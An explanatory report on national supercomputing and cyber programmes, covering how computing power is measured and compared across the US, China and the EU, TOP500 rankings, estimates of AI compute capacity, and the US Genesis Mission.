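# National computing and cybersecurity programmes and their role in AI and military competition

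## What national computing programmes are and what they are for

A national computing programme is a government-directed effort, with its own budget and goals, to build or secure large computers. Their uses include weather forecasting, drug research, nuclear weapons and, more recently, artificial intelligence. A national cyber programme consists of the agencies, laws and budgets a state uses to defend computer networks and attack those of others. The United States and China run the largest programmes, and many other states run smaller or partial ones.

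In a national computing programme, ministers first decide that the country should have a certain amount of computing power (the rate at which machines can do arithmetic, or the stock of machines a country can use), and officials then work out who gets to use it. Most government computer purchases are part of neither a computing programme nor a cyber programme. A tax office that rents servers to process returns, for example, is buying a tool for a job it already had. Cyber programmes mostly concern networks that the state does not own, such as those of power companies, hospitals and foreign governments, whereas ordinary IT security protects an organisation's own systems, as when a ministry patches its laptops. Cyber programmes also rest on legal powers that private security firms generally lack, above all permission to break into computers abroad.

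Private data centres are harder to distinguish from national programmes. The largest belong to hyperscalers, cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Hyperscalers sell computing to any paying customer, while government programmes usually allocate it by rule. But governments also rent from these companies and subsidise others. Abu Dhabi's "sovereign" cloud has a government sponsor and a budget of $3.54 billion, and it runs on more than 4,000 Nvidia chips in a cloud region operated by the American company Oracle. In South Korea, SK Telecom bought its own chips to train a language model that the science ministry helped to fund. Both projects appear in *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS counts a project if a government backs it, ties it explicitly to national strategic interests and puts material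 public money into domestic computing, models or data. This definition is workable but broad, since a company's own cluster can qualify if it has a public grant and a stated national purpose.

### Speed, precision and chips

Engineers measure a computer's speed in floating-point operations per second, or FLOPS. These operations are mostly additions and multiplications of numbers with a fractional part. A petaflop/s is 10^15 operations per second and an exaflop/s is 10^18. A person doing one operation a second would need about 32 billion years to do what a one-exaflop/s computer does in one second.

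A flop/s figure means little without the precision, the number of bits used to represent each number. A 64-bit number carries about 16 decimal digits and a 32-bit number about seven, while a 4-bit number can take at most 16 different values. In a simulation of the climate or of an explosion, the result of each small step feeds into the next, so rounding errors can accumulate, and scientists have mostly used 64 bits to limit them. A neural network spreads what it has learned over billions of adjustable numbers, none of which has to be exact, so AI developers can use 16, 8 or even 4 bits. For this reason, Agullo, Anzt and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-Precision Computing for Scientific Discovery*, hope that their field will stop quoting flop/s figures without the precision, but the practice continues and makes AI machines look more powerful than they are.

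Chip designs have split in the same way. An ordinary processor handles varied instructions a few at a time, while an AI accelerator performs many low-precision operations at once. The best-known accelerator is the GPU, originally a graphics chip, and Google makes its own, the TPU. Peak speeds show how far accelerators have moved away from simulation. *SGEMM-cube* (2025) lists these speeds for several American and Chinese chips. Matsuoka (2026), who directs the RIKEN centre in Kobe, home of Japan's national supercomputer, adds Nvidia's B300 in *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)*.

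| Chip | Low-precision speed (trillion operations per second) | 64-bit speed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenwei SW26010-Pro (China) | 55.3 at 16 bits | 14.0 | 4 |
| Nvidia H100 (US) | 989 at 16 bits | 34 | 29 |
| Huawei Ascend 910A (China) | 256 at 16 bits | none listed | – |
| Nvidia B300 (US) | 10,000 at 4 bits | 1.2 | about 8,300 |

The B300's ratio is partly due to comparing its 64-bit speed with its 4-bit speed rather than its 16-bit speed. But the B300 is also slow at 64-bit operations compared with Nvidia's B200, a chip of the same design family, which reached about 40 trillion per second.

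Exascale conventionally means sustaining at least one exaflop/s in 64-bit arithmetic, but the US and EU legal definitions don't specify the number of bits. The White House's *Creating a National Strategic Computing Initiative* (2015), the executive order in which President Obama called for an exascale machine, applies the term to any system operating at a thousand petaflops. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021), the law behind the EU's shared supercomputers, sets the threshold at 10^18 operations per second. If these definitions are read literally, a hundred B300 chips working at 4 bits would meet them on peak speed, whereas at 64 bits it would take more than 800,000. Supercomputing centres avoid this ambiguity by naming the benchmark. HPL, which is used for the TOP500 ranking of the world's fastest machines, uses 64-bit arithmetic, while HPL-MxP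 also uses lower precision.

Whether a state can buy one machine for both simulation and AI is now an open question. Matsuoka thinks it often can, by using emulation, in which software breaks each 64-bit number into several low-precision pieces, runs them through the fast AI circuits and reassembles the answer. In his model, a B300 could deliver up to about 135 trillion operations per second at 64-bit quality, roughly a hundred times its native 64-bit speed. He calls the result conditional and concedes that one common calculation, the three-dimensional Fourier transform, would still run several times slower than the chip's memory allows. Agullo and colleagues add that emulated arithmetic does not match native 64-bit results bit for bit and can cover a narrower range of numbers. Matsuoka's figure is so far only a modelled upper limit, which is weak evidence for buying a machine that a country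 will use for years.

Training builds an AI model from data by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, and inference runs the finished model to produce answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. It also finds that recent gains have come increasingly from extra computing during inference, so a country that wants the benefit of advanced AI needs machines for inference as well as for training. Few governments try to build a frontier model, which is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Most governments with a model project adapt an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and run, to local data. According to CNAS, this costs a fraction as much.

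### The working parts

A computing programme has five parts: a goal and someone with authority over it, funding and a procurement process, chips, sites with electricity, and rules on who gets computing time. The European programme, EuroHPC, is a useful example because its founders had to write all of these into law.

Several bodies usually share authority over a programme. Obama's order named three agencies to lead, two to do basic research and five to use the machines, all under a council chaired by officials from the White House science and budget offices. In EuroHPC, a governing board of the EU and the participating countries makes the decisions, but only those who pay for a machine may vote on buying and running it.

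As adopted in 2021, the European regulation provided up to €3.08 billion of EU money, on condition that the participating countries at least matched it. The American order provided no money and left the amounts to Congress. A programme can be announced years before it is funded. Buyers often sign the contract for a leading machine before the machine exists. They may design it together with the supplier, a practice known as co-design, and the finished system then has to pass an acceptance test against its specification.

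Governments control chips less than any other part of their computing programmes. According to CNAS, the American firm Nvidia supplies the GPUs for 45 percent of publicly backed AI infrastructure projects. A supplier can raise prices or run short, and its home government can impose export controls, which require a licence before listed goods, software or services go to foreign buyers. The Council of the European Union therefore included "security of the supply chain" in its rules for selecting suppliers, covering price rises, weaker performance and alternative sources throughout a machine's life.

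To house its supercomputers, EuroHPC calls for offers from "hosting entities", usually national supercomputing centres, which provide the building and run the machine. Supplying electricity is a large part of their responsibility. Adastra2, a small French system in the CNAS index, uses 36.6 kilowatts to sustain 2.5 petaflop/s at 64 bits. At that efficiency, an exascale machine would need about 14 megawatts.

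Finally, the regulation sets rules for time on the machines, which it calls "access time". The EU's share of time on each leading machine is proportional to what it paid, up to half, and the countries that paid the rest divide the remainder. Researchers apply through open calls, and independent experts judge the applications. Public users pay nothing but must publish what they learn, while companies doing ordinary commercial work pay market prices for a limited share of the time. According to the regulation's preamble, use should focus on civilian applications, but cybersecurity work with military uses is allowed, and the EU can claim direct access in emergencies or for cases it considers essential to its security and defence.

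### The goals governments state

Official documents give four main reasons for spending the money.

Science is the easiest purpose to state in public. The U.S. Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, a plan to link national laboratories' supercomputers, AI systems and data, is meant to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. Success would be hard to measure because research productivity has no agreed unit.

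Weapons and intelligence work is an older purpose of these programmes, but it gets less space in their stated aims. The policy stated in Obama's 2015 order is about economic competitiveness and scientific discovery, and does not contain the word "weapon". But the order also assigned work to defence and intelligence agencies. It made the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the American nuclear arsenal, jointly responsible for the exascale programme with the Energy Department's science office. It assigned data analysis to the Defense Department, and the search for alternatives to standard semiconductor computing to the intelligence agencies' research arm.

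The same order was also meant to strengthen industry. Obama presented fast computers as a source of national prosperity, at a time of "growing economic dependency on and competition with other nations", and told agencies to share the benefits of the research with companies and universities as far as possible.

The European regulation explicitly seeks independence from foreign suppliers. It requires EuroHPC to contribute to the EU's "strategic autonomy" and help Europe become able to produce its own computing technology. For AI, this goal is usually called sovereign AI, meaning a government's attempt to keep control at home over some of the computing power, data or models it depends on. In practice, governments are still well short of this goal. More than three-fifths of the projects that CNAS tracks disclose at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company.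 A government that builds its own data centre to avoid American cloud firms but fills it with American chips still depends on American firms, though different ones. It does gain some control, because the data centre is under local law and a foreign cloud provider cannot switch it off. CNAS also lists culture among the motives for sovereign AI, meaning systems that reflect local languages and norms, but this applies more to models than to machines.

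These lists of goals deserve some caution. Most programmes claim several goals without ranking them, and ministers seeking funding have an incentive to mention them all. Budgets and rules for allocating computing time are better evidence of priorities where governments publish them.

### Where computing and cyber programmes meet

Codebreaking is the oldest connection. Take a cipher with a 56-bit key, such as the old American standard DES. It has about 7 × 10^16 possible keys. If testing one key costs a thousand operations, a machine doing 10^18 operations per second gets through all of them in a little over a minute. With a 128-bit key, the same machine would need about 10^16 years. Sheer size therefore does not open a sound modern cipher. It pays off where keys are short or badly made, or where mathematics offers a shortcut, as with the RSA system, whose keys fall to anyone who can factor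 a large enough number. (FLOPS are only a rough guide here, since codebreakers mostly use whole-number arithmetic.)

AI is a newer link between computing power and cybersecurity. Models trained on large computers can search software for flaws, including zero-day vulnerabilities, which have no fix because the software's maker does not yet know of them. Bengio and colleagues report that an AI agent identified 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in real software in one competition in 2025, and models have improved since. An agency with more accelerators can run more such agents over more code, so its computing power translates fairly directly into the number of flaws it can find. It can then have the flaws fixed or keep them for break-ins. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether AI will help attackers or defenders more, and so how it will shift the offence–defence balance, which is whether attacking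 or defending is cheaper and easier for given actors at a given time.

National computing centres are also targets, because each holds the work of many organisations and one successful break-in can expose them all. Yee reported for CNN, in *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China's supercomputers*, that a hacker was offering more than 10 petabytes of data, supposedly including missile schematics, from the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin. The theft remains an allegation, though experts believe the data came from the centre. The centre serves more than 6,000 clients, including defence agencies, and that number is reason enough for a foreign intelligence service to attempt a break-in.

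### Timeline

- 2008: The first petaflop/s computer enters operation, in the United States.
- July 2015: President Obama signs the order for a National Strategic Computing Initiative.
- September 2018: The EU and participating countries set up EuroHPC.
- July 2021: The Council of the EU replaces EuroHPC's founding law and extends the programme to 2033.
- May 2022: Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, becomes the first publicly announced exascale computer.
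- June 2024: The Council adds "AI factories", computing sites with support for AI developers, to EuroHPC's aims, as the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert records.
- August 2024: Britain cancels the exascale computer it had announced the year before.
- 2025: JUPITER, in Germany, becomes Europe's first exascale computer.
- November 2025: President Trump signs the order for the Genesis Mission and its shared computing platform, as the trade publication CIO Dive reported.
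- June 2026: LineShine, at the national centre in Shenzhen, takes first place in the TOP500, an event that its lead university marked in Sun Yat-sen University's *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking*.

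## How national computing power is measured and compared

Supercomputing centres report up to three scores for their largest machines, and a machine that ranks first on one can rank fourth on another. The scores come from the HPL, HPCG and HPL-MxP tests, which all measure how fast a computer solves a very large set of linear equations. The tests differ in the structure of the equations and in how precise the arithmetic must be.

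### The three benchmarks

The TOP500 list, which began in 1993 and appears every June and November, ranks supercomputers by their score on High Performance Linpack (HPL). HPL times a computer as it solves a dense system of linear equations, in which every unknown appears in every equation. Solving n equations takes about (2/3)n³ operations at 64 bits, and the score is the number of operations divided by the time taken. Ten million equations need about 6.7 × 10^20 operations, which would take the current leader five minutes. The processor uses each number many times after fetching it from memory, so slow memory has little effect on the score, and a good machine reaches most of its theoretical peak speed.

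In most simulations of weather or air flow, each point on a grid depends only on its neighbours. The HPCG (High-Performance Conjugate Gradient) benchmark imitates this pattern with equations of at most 27 terms each. The computer does only about two operations for each coefficient it fetches, so it spends most of its time waiting for data. Its HPCG score is therefore usually 1 percent or less of its score on HPL (High-Performance Linpack). Japan's Fugaku reaches 3.6 percent because its processors have unusually fast memory for their arithmetic speed. It ranks third on HPCG and ninth on HPL.

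HPL-MxP returns to dense equations but allows most of the arithmetic to be done in low precision. The computer then corrects the rounding errors in a few further passes, until the answer is as accurate as a 64-bit one. The score is again HPL's operation count divided by the time taken, so a machine with fast low-precision circuits can score many times its HPL figure. HPL-MxP is the closest of the three tests to AI work, though it still solves equations and does not run a neural network.

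TOP500's June announcement, *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), lists the scores of the four fastest machines. El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora all belong to U.S. Department of Energy laboratories.

| Machine | HPL (exaflop/s) | HPCG (petaflop/s) | HPL-MxP (exaflop/s) | HPL-MxP ÷ HPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine (China) | 2.198 | 22.00 | 7.92 | 3.6 |
| El Capitan (US) | 1.809 | 17.41 | 16.7 | 9.2 |
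| Frontier (US) | 1.353 | 14.05 | 11.4 | 8.4 |
| Aurora (US) | 1.012 | 5.61 | 11.6 | 11.5 |

### LineShine

LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, is the first Chinese machine to lead the TOP500 since 2017. It kept first place in November, when TOP500 (2026) reported no change in the top ten. It has 13.79 million cores, with 304 on each chip, which works out to 45,360 processors. These are custom Chinese chips called LX2, and the network that links them and the operating system are also Chinese. The cores are Arm-based, according to ITPro's *A Chinese supercomputer just secured first place on the Top500 list* (2026), so the design uses a British company's instruction set. Nobody has confirmed which factory made the chips, but Tom's Hardware names SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker, as the obvious candidate by elimination.

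China's LineShine supercomputer is impressive for simulation. Each of its LX2 chips has a peak of about 60 trillion 64-bit operations per second, roughly four times that of the Shenwei SW26010-Pro, an earlier Chinese supercomputer chip. LineShine draws 42.2 megawatts, while El Capitan draws a little under 30, judging by its published efficiency. LineShine is therefore 22 percent faster than El Capitan but uses about 42 percent more power.

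In low precision the order reverses, and El Capitan is more than twice as fast as LineShine. LineShine has only general-purpose processors, whereas the American machines have accelerators with dedicated low-precision circuits. US export controls keep the best accelerators out of China. Experts interviewed by Reuters said the ranking does not make LineShine the world's fastest computer for AI, citing recent changes in the computing industry and the way the list is compiled (The Express Tribune, 2026). They seem to be right, and if anything they understate the case, because El Capitan is itself small compared with the machines that AI companies now use.

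China's reason for submitting any result is less clear. Its supercomputer owners stopped reporting to the TOP500 in 2022, "presumably to reduce scrutiny and avoid U.S. sanctions", according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the world's AI machines. They kept building, and in November 2025 insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) described China as known to have several exascale-class systems outside the list. If owners stopped reporting because they feared sanctions, LineShine's Chinese parts may explain the new entry, since sanctions do less harm to an owner who buys little abroad. However, no other large Chinese system appeared on the November list, so the ranking is still poor evidence about the rest of China's supercomputers.

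### From a benchmark score to a training run

A benchmark score gives a rough idea of what a machine could do for AI. Take a training run of 10^26 operations, which is large but not a record: the biggest run in Epoch AI's records, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about five times as many. (Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that tracks the computing behind AI.) At LineShine's HPL-MxP speed the calculation is

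10^26 ÷ (7.92 × 10^18 per second) ≈ 12.6 million seconds ≈ 146 days.

At El Capitan's speed of 16.7 × 10^18 per second, the same run takes about 6 million seconds, or 69 days.

Real training would not match these figures closely, because the processors have to exchange results after every step, some fail along the way, and the software may not suit the chips well. Pilz and colleagues assume that training runs achieve 40 percent of a machine's peak speed. They also estimate that El Capitan has 22 percent of the 16-bit peak speed of Colossus, a cluster that xAI built in Tennessee with 200,000 Nvidia chips. These numbers imply about 66 days for El Capitan, which is close to 69. The agreement is partly luck, since the two methods have little in common, but it suggests that the estimate for El Capitan is not badly wrong.

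No such check is possible for LineShine, because TOP500's announcement gives only its 64-bit peak. It would probably need more than 146 days, because most AI software was written for GPUs and engineers would have to adapt it to a new kind of processor. Lower precision could shorten the time, since most frontier training runs now seem to use 8-bit numbers, and a chip with fast 8-bit circuits would finish sooner than its 16-bit speed implies. Both calculations also assume that a national centre would dedicate its whole machine to the run for months, which would mean turning away nearly all its other users. Colossus would need about 15 days on the same 40 percent assumption.

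### What the TOP500 leaves out

Colossus and nearly all other large AI clusters are missing from the TOP500's top ten. Entry is voluntary, and companies have little reason to take part. Pilz and colleagues point out that running HPL takes a valuable machine and its engineers away from paying work, and that firms prefer to keep rivals uncertain about their largest systems. Some public owners also stay out. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* says that China's national laboratories and the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois boycott the list.

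The gap is widening. The November 2026 list had 27 new systems, the fewest ever and down from 45 a year earlier. Meanwhile, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, Epoch AI reported in October.

Even a complete list would rank AI machines inaccurately, because HPL uses 64-bit arithmetic and AI work mostly uses lower precision. Eagle, a Microsoft cloud system in seventh place, is one of the few hyperscaler machines near the top. It beats Fugaku by about a quarter on HPL, but at 8 bits it is nearly seven times as fast, according to figures from Pilz and colleagues, because Eagle has GPUs and Fugaku has none. Eagle is also small by current standards. Its 8-bit speed equals that of fewer than 15,000 H100 chips, while Epoch AI puts Colossus 2, the successor to Colossus and the largest AI data centre in the world, at the equivalent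 of 1,475,000 H100s, about a hundred times Eagle's capacity.

### Counting clusters from the outside

Researchers who want to compare countries' AI computing power have to identify individual machines. Pilz and colleagues ran automated web searches for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster", covering 2019 to early 2025 in 12-day windows. The searches found more than 20,000 web pages and about 2,500 possible machines, which the team checked by hand and combined with the TOP500 and other lists. They counted a system if it had chips suited to AI, stood on one campus and had at least 1 percent of the speed of the world's leading AI machine at the time. After they removed planned systems, probable duplicates and doubtful cases, 470 machines remained.

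The researchers estimated speed by multiplying the number of chips by the speed on the manufacturer's data sheet. Where the owner had not published a power figure, they multiplied the chips' rated power by about two to account for other equipment in the servers, then by a smaller factor for cooling. These estimates agree well with the figures owners do publish. The cost estimates are much less certain. The researchers expect them to be within a factor of three of the true cost in nine cases out of ten, so Colossus, which they put at $7 billion, could plausibly have cost $3 billion or $20 billion.

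The bigger weakness is incomplete coverage. Pilz and colleagues estimate that they found 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, and their coverage is uneven. They found 43 percent of Meta's capacity but none of Apple's, and only about 2 percent of the chips that Nvidia designed for sale in China. They argue that the overall distribution is still broadly right, and their cross-checks against other country data partly support this. But one large missing site could noticeably change a country's share.

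China's computing power is the hardest to measure. The team kept its Chinese sources and search methods private because Chinese websites cited in earlier public reports had disappeared or been replaced with malware. The public dataset also omits the names of Chinese machines and rounds their figures. The precaution is reasonable, but outsiders cannot check the entries that matter most for a comparison with the United States. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who used Epoch AI's data, treat the Chinese numbers as lower bounds.

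Epoch AI, which hosted the dataset, has since retired it and now works mainly from satellite images. The approach, described in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, works because nearly all the electricity entering a data centre leaves as heat. Analysts count the cooling units outside a building and the fans on each one, then use product specifications to estimate how much heat they can remove. That gives the power available to the computers. Dividing this by the power each chip needs, with an allowance for the rest of the server, gives the number of chips. The analysts often have to infer the type of chip from what the owner was buying at the time. They express the result in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would match the site's peak 8-bit speed, and use building permits and company statements as checks.

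At a Google site in Omaha, analysts counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling, which almost exactly matched a permit. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they first mistook the type of cooling and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. They now expect a power estimate to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value four times out of five. Estimates of computing capacity must be less certain where analysts have to guess which chips a site uses. The method also does not work at some sites, including Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans visible from above.

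By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it had covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, up from 10 to 20 percent. The 90 percent confidence interval was wide, at 30 to 79 percent, because the world total is still uncertain.

### Who owns the machines, and where they are

In 2019 companies owned about 40 percent of the AI computing power in Pilz and colleagues' dataset, and governments and universities owned most of the rest. By 2025 companies owned about 80 percent and the public sector about 15 percent, with the remainder in mixed ownership. The leading public machines became 1.9 times faster each year, while the leading company machines became 2.7 times faster. Much of this gap is due to spending. El Capitan and Frontier, the most expensive government machines, cost about $600 million each, less than a tenth of the estimated cost of the company-owned Colossus. The true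 company share is probably higher than the dataset shows, because companies announce their machines less consistently than governments do.

Newer ownership figures count chips sold instead of sites found. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power by the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. This is not a direct update of the 80 percent figure, because the remaining 29 percent includes many other companies as well as governments. Ownership figures also do not show who uses the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits rented chips to the cloud company, so chips that a ministry rents from Microsoft count as Microsoft's. The same page groups chips sold to Chinese companies under "China", though the Chinese state does not necessarily own them.

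Pilz and colleagues found that about 75 percent of AI computing power was in the United States and 15 percent in China as of March 2025, a ratio of five to one. Their data also support a ratio of nearly eight to one. The first ratio compares 16-bit speeds. The second uses H100-equivalents, which rate each chip by its speed in its fastest AI format, and many of the chips in China run little or no faster below 16 bits. The choice of format can therefore make the American lead look larger or smaller for the same machines.

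The most recent national shares come from customs records. According to an October 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. The difference from the 15 percent estimated for China 19 months earlier does not show that its share fell, because the earlier study counted the clusters it could find, while the later one traced shipments. Smuggling is another source of error. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. If that is right, counts that omit smuggled chips, as the ownership figures do, would have to be raised by half. Counts of machines in China also omit the computing that Chinese companies rent abroad.

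The United States is far ahead in all of these estimates, and smuggling on the scale Epoch AI describes would not change that. The exact size of its lead is much less certain.

### Huawei's site at Horinger

Comparing single sites avoids some of these problems. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China and uses the company's own Ascend chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* traces its growth building by building. Analysts judged that the first building was running in June 2025 because coloured smears on the satellite image showed that cooling fans were spinning. They judged that the second was running in May 2026 from the same evidence and from cars parked outside. A third followed in August, bringing the site to an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts.

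On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI put Horinger's computing capacity at 7 percent of that of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. Colossus 2 grew to 1,475,000 H100-equivalents during the month, which reduced Horinger's share to about 5.5 percent. Horinger has nearly 14 percent of the electricity that Colossus 2 can draw, so each megawatt there supports well under half as much computing. The site is held back by less efficient chips rather than by a shortage of energy.

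H100-equivalents may also overstate the site's computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an independent estimate that uses the same unit, warns that operations per second do not account for memory, data transfer speed or software quality. Epoch AI likewise cautions that the rated speed of Huawei's chips may not reflect their performance in practice.

Horinger is still a far better indicator of China's AI capacity than LineShine. At 40 percent of its peak 8-bit speed, Horinger would run about eight times as fast as LineShine did on HPL-MxP and would finish the run of 10^26 operations in about 18 days. Yet LineShine ranks first on the TOP500, and Horinger is not in the top ten.

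### Reading an announced figure

Comparing announced speeds requires knowing the precision at which each was measured. A Chinese government project aimed for a national total of 300 exaflop/s in 2025, measured at 32 bits (Hanso, 2025). *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports that a Chinese industry conference announced a total of 788 exaflop/s for June 2025, but at 16 bits. AI chips typically run at least twice as fast at 16 bits as at 32, so the two totals may be close, even though the second appears to be more than double the target. Converting one into the other would require a list of the chips. Nvidia's data sheets can also mislead, because they normally quote speeds "with sparsity", a shortcut that doubles the figure by skipping some of the zeros in a calculation but that most work cannot use.

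Peak speed also differs from sustained speed. When a government announces a peak speed, it is giving the speed its chips could reach if they never waited for data. LineShine's peak is 2.736 exaflop/s. It reaches 80 percent of that on HPL, which is a good result on a test that suits it, and 0.8 percent on HPCG. AI training falls in between, at perhaps 40 percent. Figures for AI data centres, including those in H100-equivalents, are nearly always peaks, so they need adjusting before they can be compared with benchmark scores. Power figures have a similar problem, since an AI data centre's average draw is typically 60 to 80 percent of its capacity.

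Finally, a comparison should distinguish systems that are running from those still planned or being built. Pilz and colleagues dropped 113 planned systems from their 825 entries. Horinger could reach 351 megawatts in early 2028, twice its present capacity, if a building still under construction is finished and Huawei installs chips that were not yet there. There is also an unconfirmed report of 50 buildings. Plans slip in richer places too. Microsoft paused the second phase of its Wisconsin site in January 2025. For a partly built site, the useful number is the capacity running on a stated date. The date matters because the record for a single AI data centre is doubling every seven months, so a figure from last year is a poor guide to who is ahead now.

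## The United States: national laboratories, chip companies and the Genesis Mission

The American government keeps its largest computers at the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories. It owns nearly all of these laboratories, while universities and companies manage most of them under contract. The department usually takes most of a decade to buy a leading machine. Since late 2025 it has also used a faster method, in which chip and cloud companies supply the machine and some of the money. Much of the Genesis Mission, the department's programme for using AI in science, depends on this faster method.

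### Frontier, from need to use

The department acquired Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, through the slow method. Before anyone chooses a design, the department approves a "mission need", a formal statement of what its scientists cannot do with the machines they have. It then separately approves the general approach, a fixed cost and schedule, the start of the main work and its completion. It uses the same sequence for particle accelerators.

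The Energy Department includes the project in its annual budget request, and Congress votes on the funding one year at a time, so a machine that takes five years to build needs funding in five budgets. President Obama's National Strategic Computing Initiative of 2015, which called for an exascale machine, also depended on these annual votes. His budget for 2017 requested $285 million for the Energy Department's share of the initiative and $33 million for the National Science Foundation's.

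In 2016 the department set up the Exascale Computing Project to turn Obama's goal into working software and hardware. The project spent about $1.8 billion over seven years, not including the machines, which the laboratories bought from their own budgets. Most scientific programs could not use GPUs well, so the project paid teams to rewrite two dozen of them and to build the shared software they relied on. It also paid for joint design work with suppliers before any of them had won a contract. In June 2017 it awarded $258 million to six American companies, including AMD, Cray, Intel and Nvidia, for research on processors, memory and networks. The companies had to cover at least 40 percent of the cost.

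In April 2018 the Oak Ridge, Livermore and Argonne laboratories jointly sought bids for up to three machines at $400 million to $600 million each. In May 2019 the department announced that Cray would build Frontier with AMD chips, under a contract worth more than $600 million. The price also covered development work, small early systems for programmers to practise on, and several years of support. The computer maker HPE bought Cray later that year and took over the job.

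Frontier's cabinets arrived in 2021, and in May 2022 the machine took first place in the TOP500 with 1.1 exaflop/s. It was not yet ready for ordinary users. It has more than 37,000 GPUs, and with so many parts, something failed every few hours. Oak Ridge also had to run acceptance tests, which check that the hardware works, that programs give correct answers at the agreed speed, and that the machine stays up under a realistic workload. Frontier opened fully to users in April 2023, nearly eight years after Obama's order.

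Researchers from any country can apply for time on Frontier. An annual competition called INCITE allocates about 60 percent of it. Outside scientists review the proposals, and laboratory staff check that the programs can use a machine that large. A second competition serves the Energy Department's own priorities, and the laboratory allocates the rest at its discretion, often to newcomers who need to test their code. Users who publish their results pay nothing, while companies that keep theirs secret pay the full cost. The government paid Frontier's suppliers in money rather than computing time, so it kept all the time to allocate.

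Critics complained in 2016 that Obama's initiative mostly gathered existing programmes under a new name. They had a point, but the exascale effort had one verifiable goal and continued through two changes of president.

### The Genesis Mission and its deadlines

President Trump signed the order for the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), compares the effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. It requires the Secretary of Energy to combine federal computers and scientific datasets into one platform. Researchers would use it to train scientific foundation models, which are general AI models for a field such as materials or biology. They would also use it to build AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks, to test hypotheses and run experiments. The president's science adviser coordinates the other agencies.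 Darío Gil, the Energy Department's under secretary for science and a former head of research at IBM, directs the mission.

The department adopted the goal of doubling American research productivity within a decade after the order, which does not include it. At a House hearing in June 2026, Republican member Jay Obernolte asked Energy Secretary Chris Wright how he would measure it. Zhang (2026) reported in *Energy Secretary Takes Heat in First House Science Hearing* that Wright suggested looking at the speed of drug discovery, or at getting $2 trillion worth of research a year for $1 trillion, which only restates the goal in dollars.

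The order sets nearer targets too, which work out to these dates:

| Due | Task |
|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 | Send the White House a list of at least 20 national science and technology challenges |
| 22 February 2026 | Identify the computers available from agencies and industry partners |
| 24 March 2026 | Choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add more securely |
| 22 July 2026 | Review the laboratories' capacity for robotic, AI-directed experiments |
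| 21 August 2026 | Seek to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge |
| 24 November 2026 | Send the president a first annual report |

All of these except the demonstration are lists, reviews or reports that circulate inside the government, so outsiders can rarely tell whether the U.S. Department of Energy was on time. It seems to have met the first deadline, since it had published a list of 26 challenges by mid-February. They range from speeding up fusion power and making the electricity grid more reliable to digitising eighty years of nuclear records. It is less clear whether the department met the March deadline, because slides it prepared after opening a call for projects on 17 March described an expert group as still "devising" the plan for cybersecurity and for vetting users.

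The demonstration was the hardest task, and the order allowed for failure. It required the secretary only to "seek to demonstrate" a first version, and only if Congress provided the money. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that the department had unveiled the platform by November. It is unclear whether the department had done so by 21 August, or whether the first version had done useful work on any of the challenges. Officials had already loosened expectations early in the year by promising to deliver the mission's goals "on an ongoing basis", as FedScoop put it in *Energy official says agency will deliver Genesis Mission goals*.

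### The platform and the laboratories

The order calls the platform the American Science and Security Platform and intends it to provide computing time, datasets, AI models, simulation tools and robotic laboratories. Under the Department of Energy's design, most users would reach these through software called the American Science Cloud. A materials scientist, for instance, could find a dataset in a shared catalogue, adapt an existing model to it and run the result on a supercomputer at another laboratory. An AI agent could manage these steps and eventually instruct a robotic laboratory to make the most promising samples. The Transformational AI Models Consortium builds the models and agents, and writes common methods for preparing data and testing what the models can do.

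According to Idaho National Laboratory, the laboratories lead five teams, which work on data, infrastructure, models, the national challenges and partnerships with companies. Oak Ridge, Argonne and Lawrence Berkeley supply the big computers, and Berkeley also runs the fast network that connects the laboratories. Jefferson Lab in Virginia is working with Berkeley on a new facility for storing and moving data. Idaho has a data store for engineering projects, and the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory has a computer called Stellar-AI. One of the 26 challenges, on cleaning up nuclear sites, would combine records and expertise from Savannah River in South Carolina with a computer at Argonne.

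Connecting these is probably harder than buying another machine. Each laboratory has its own accounts, file formats and security rules, and scientists collected much of the data for other purposes. Gil told Wilkinson that making existing datasets usable for AI still needs a huge amount of work.

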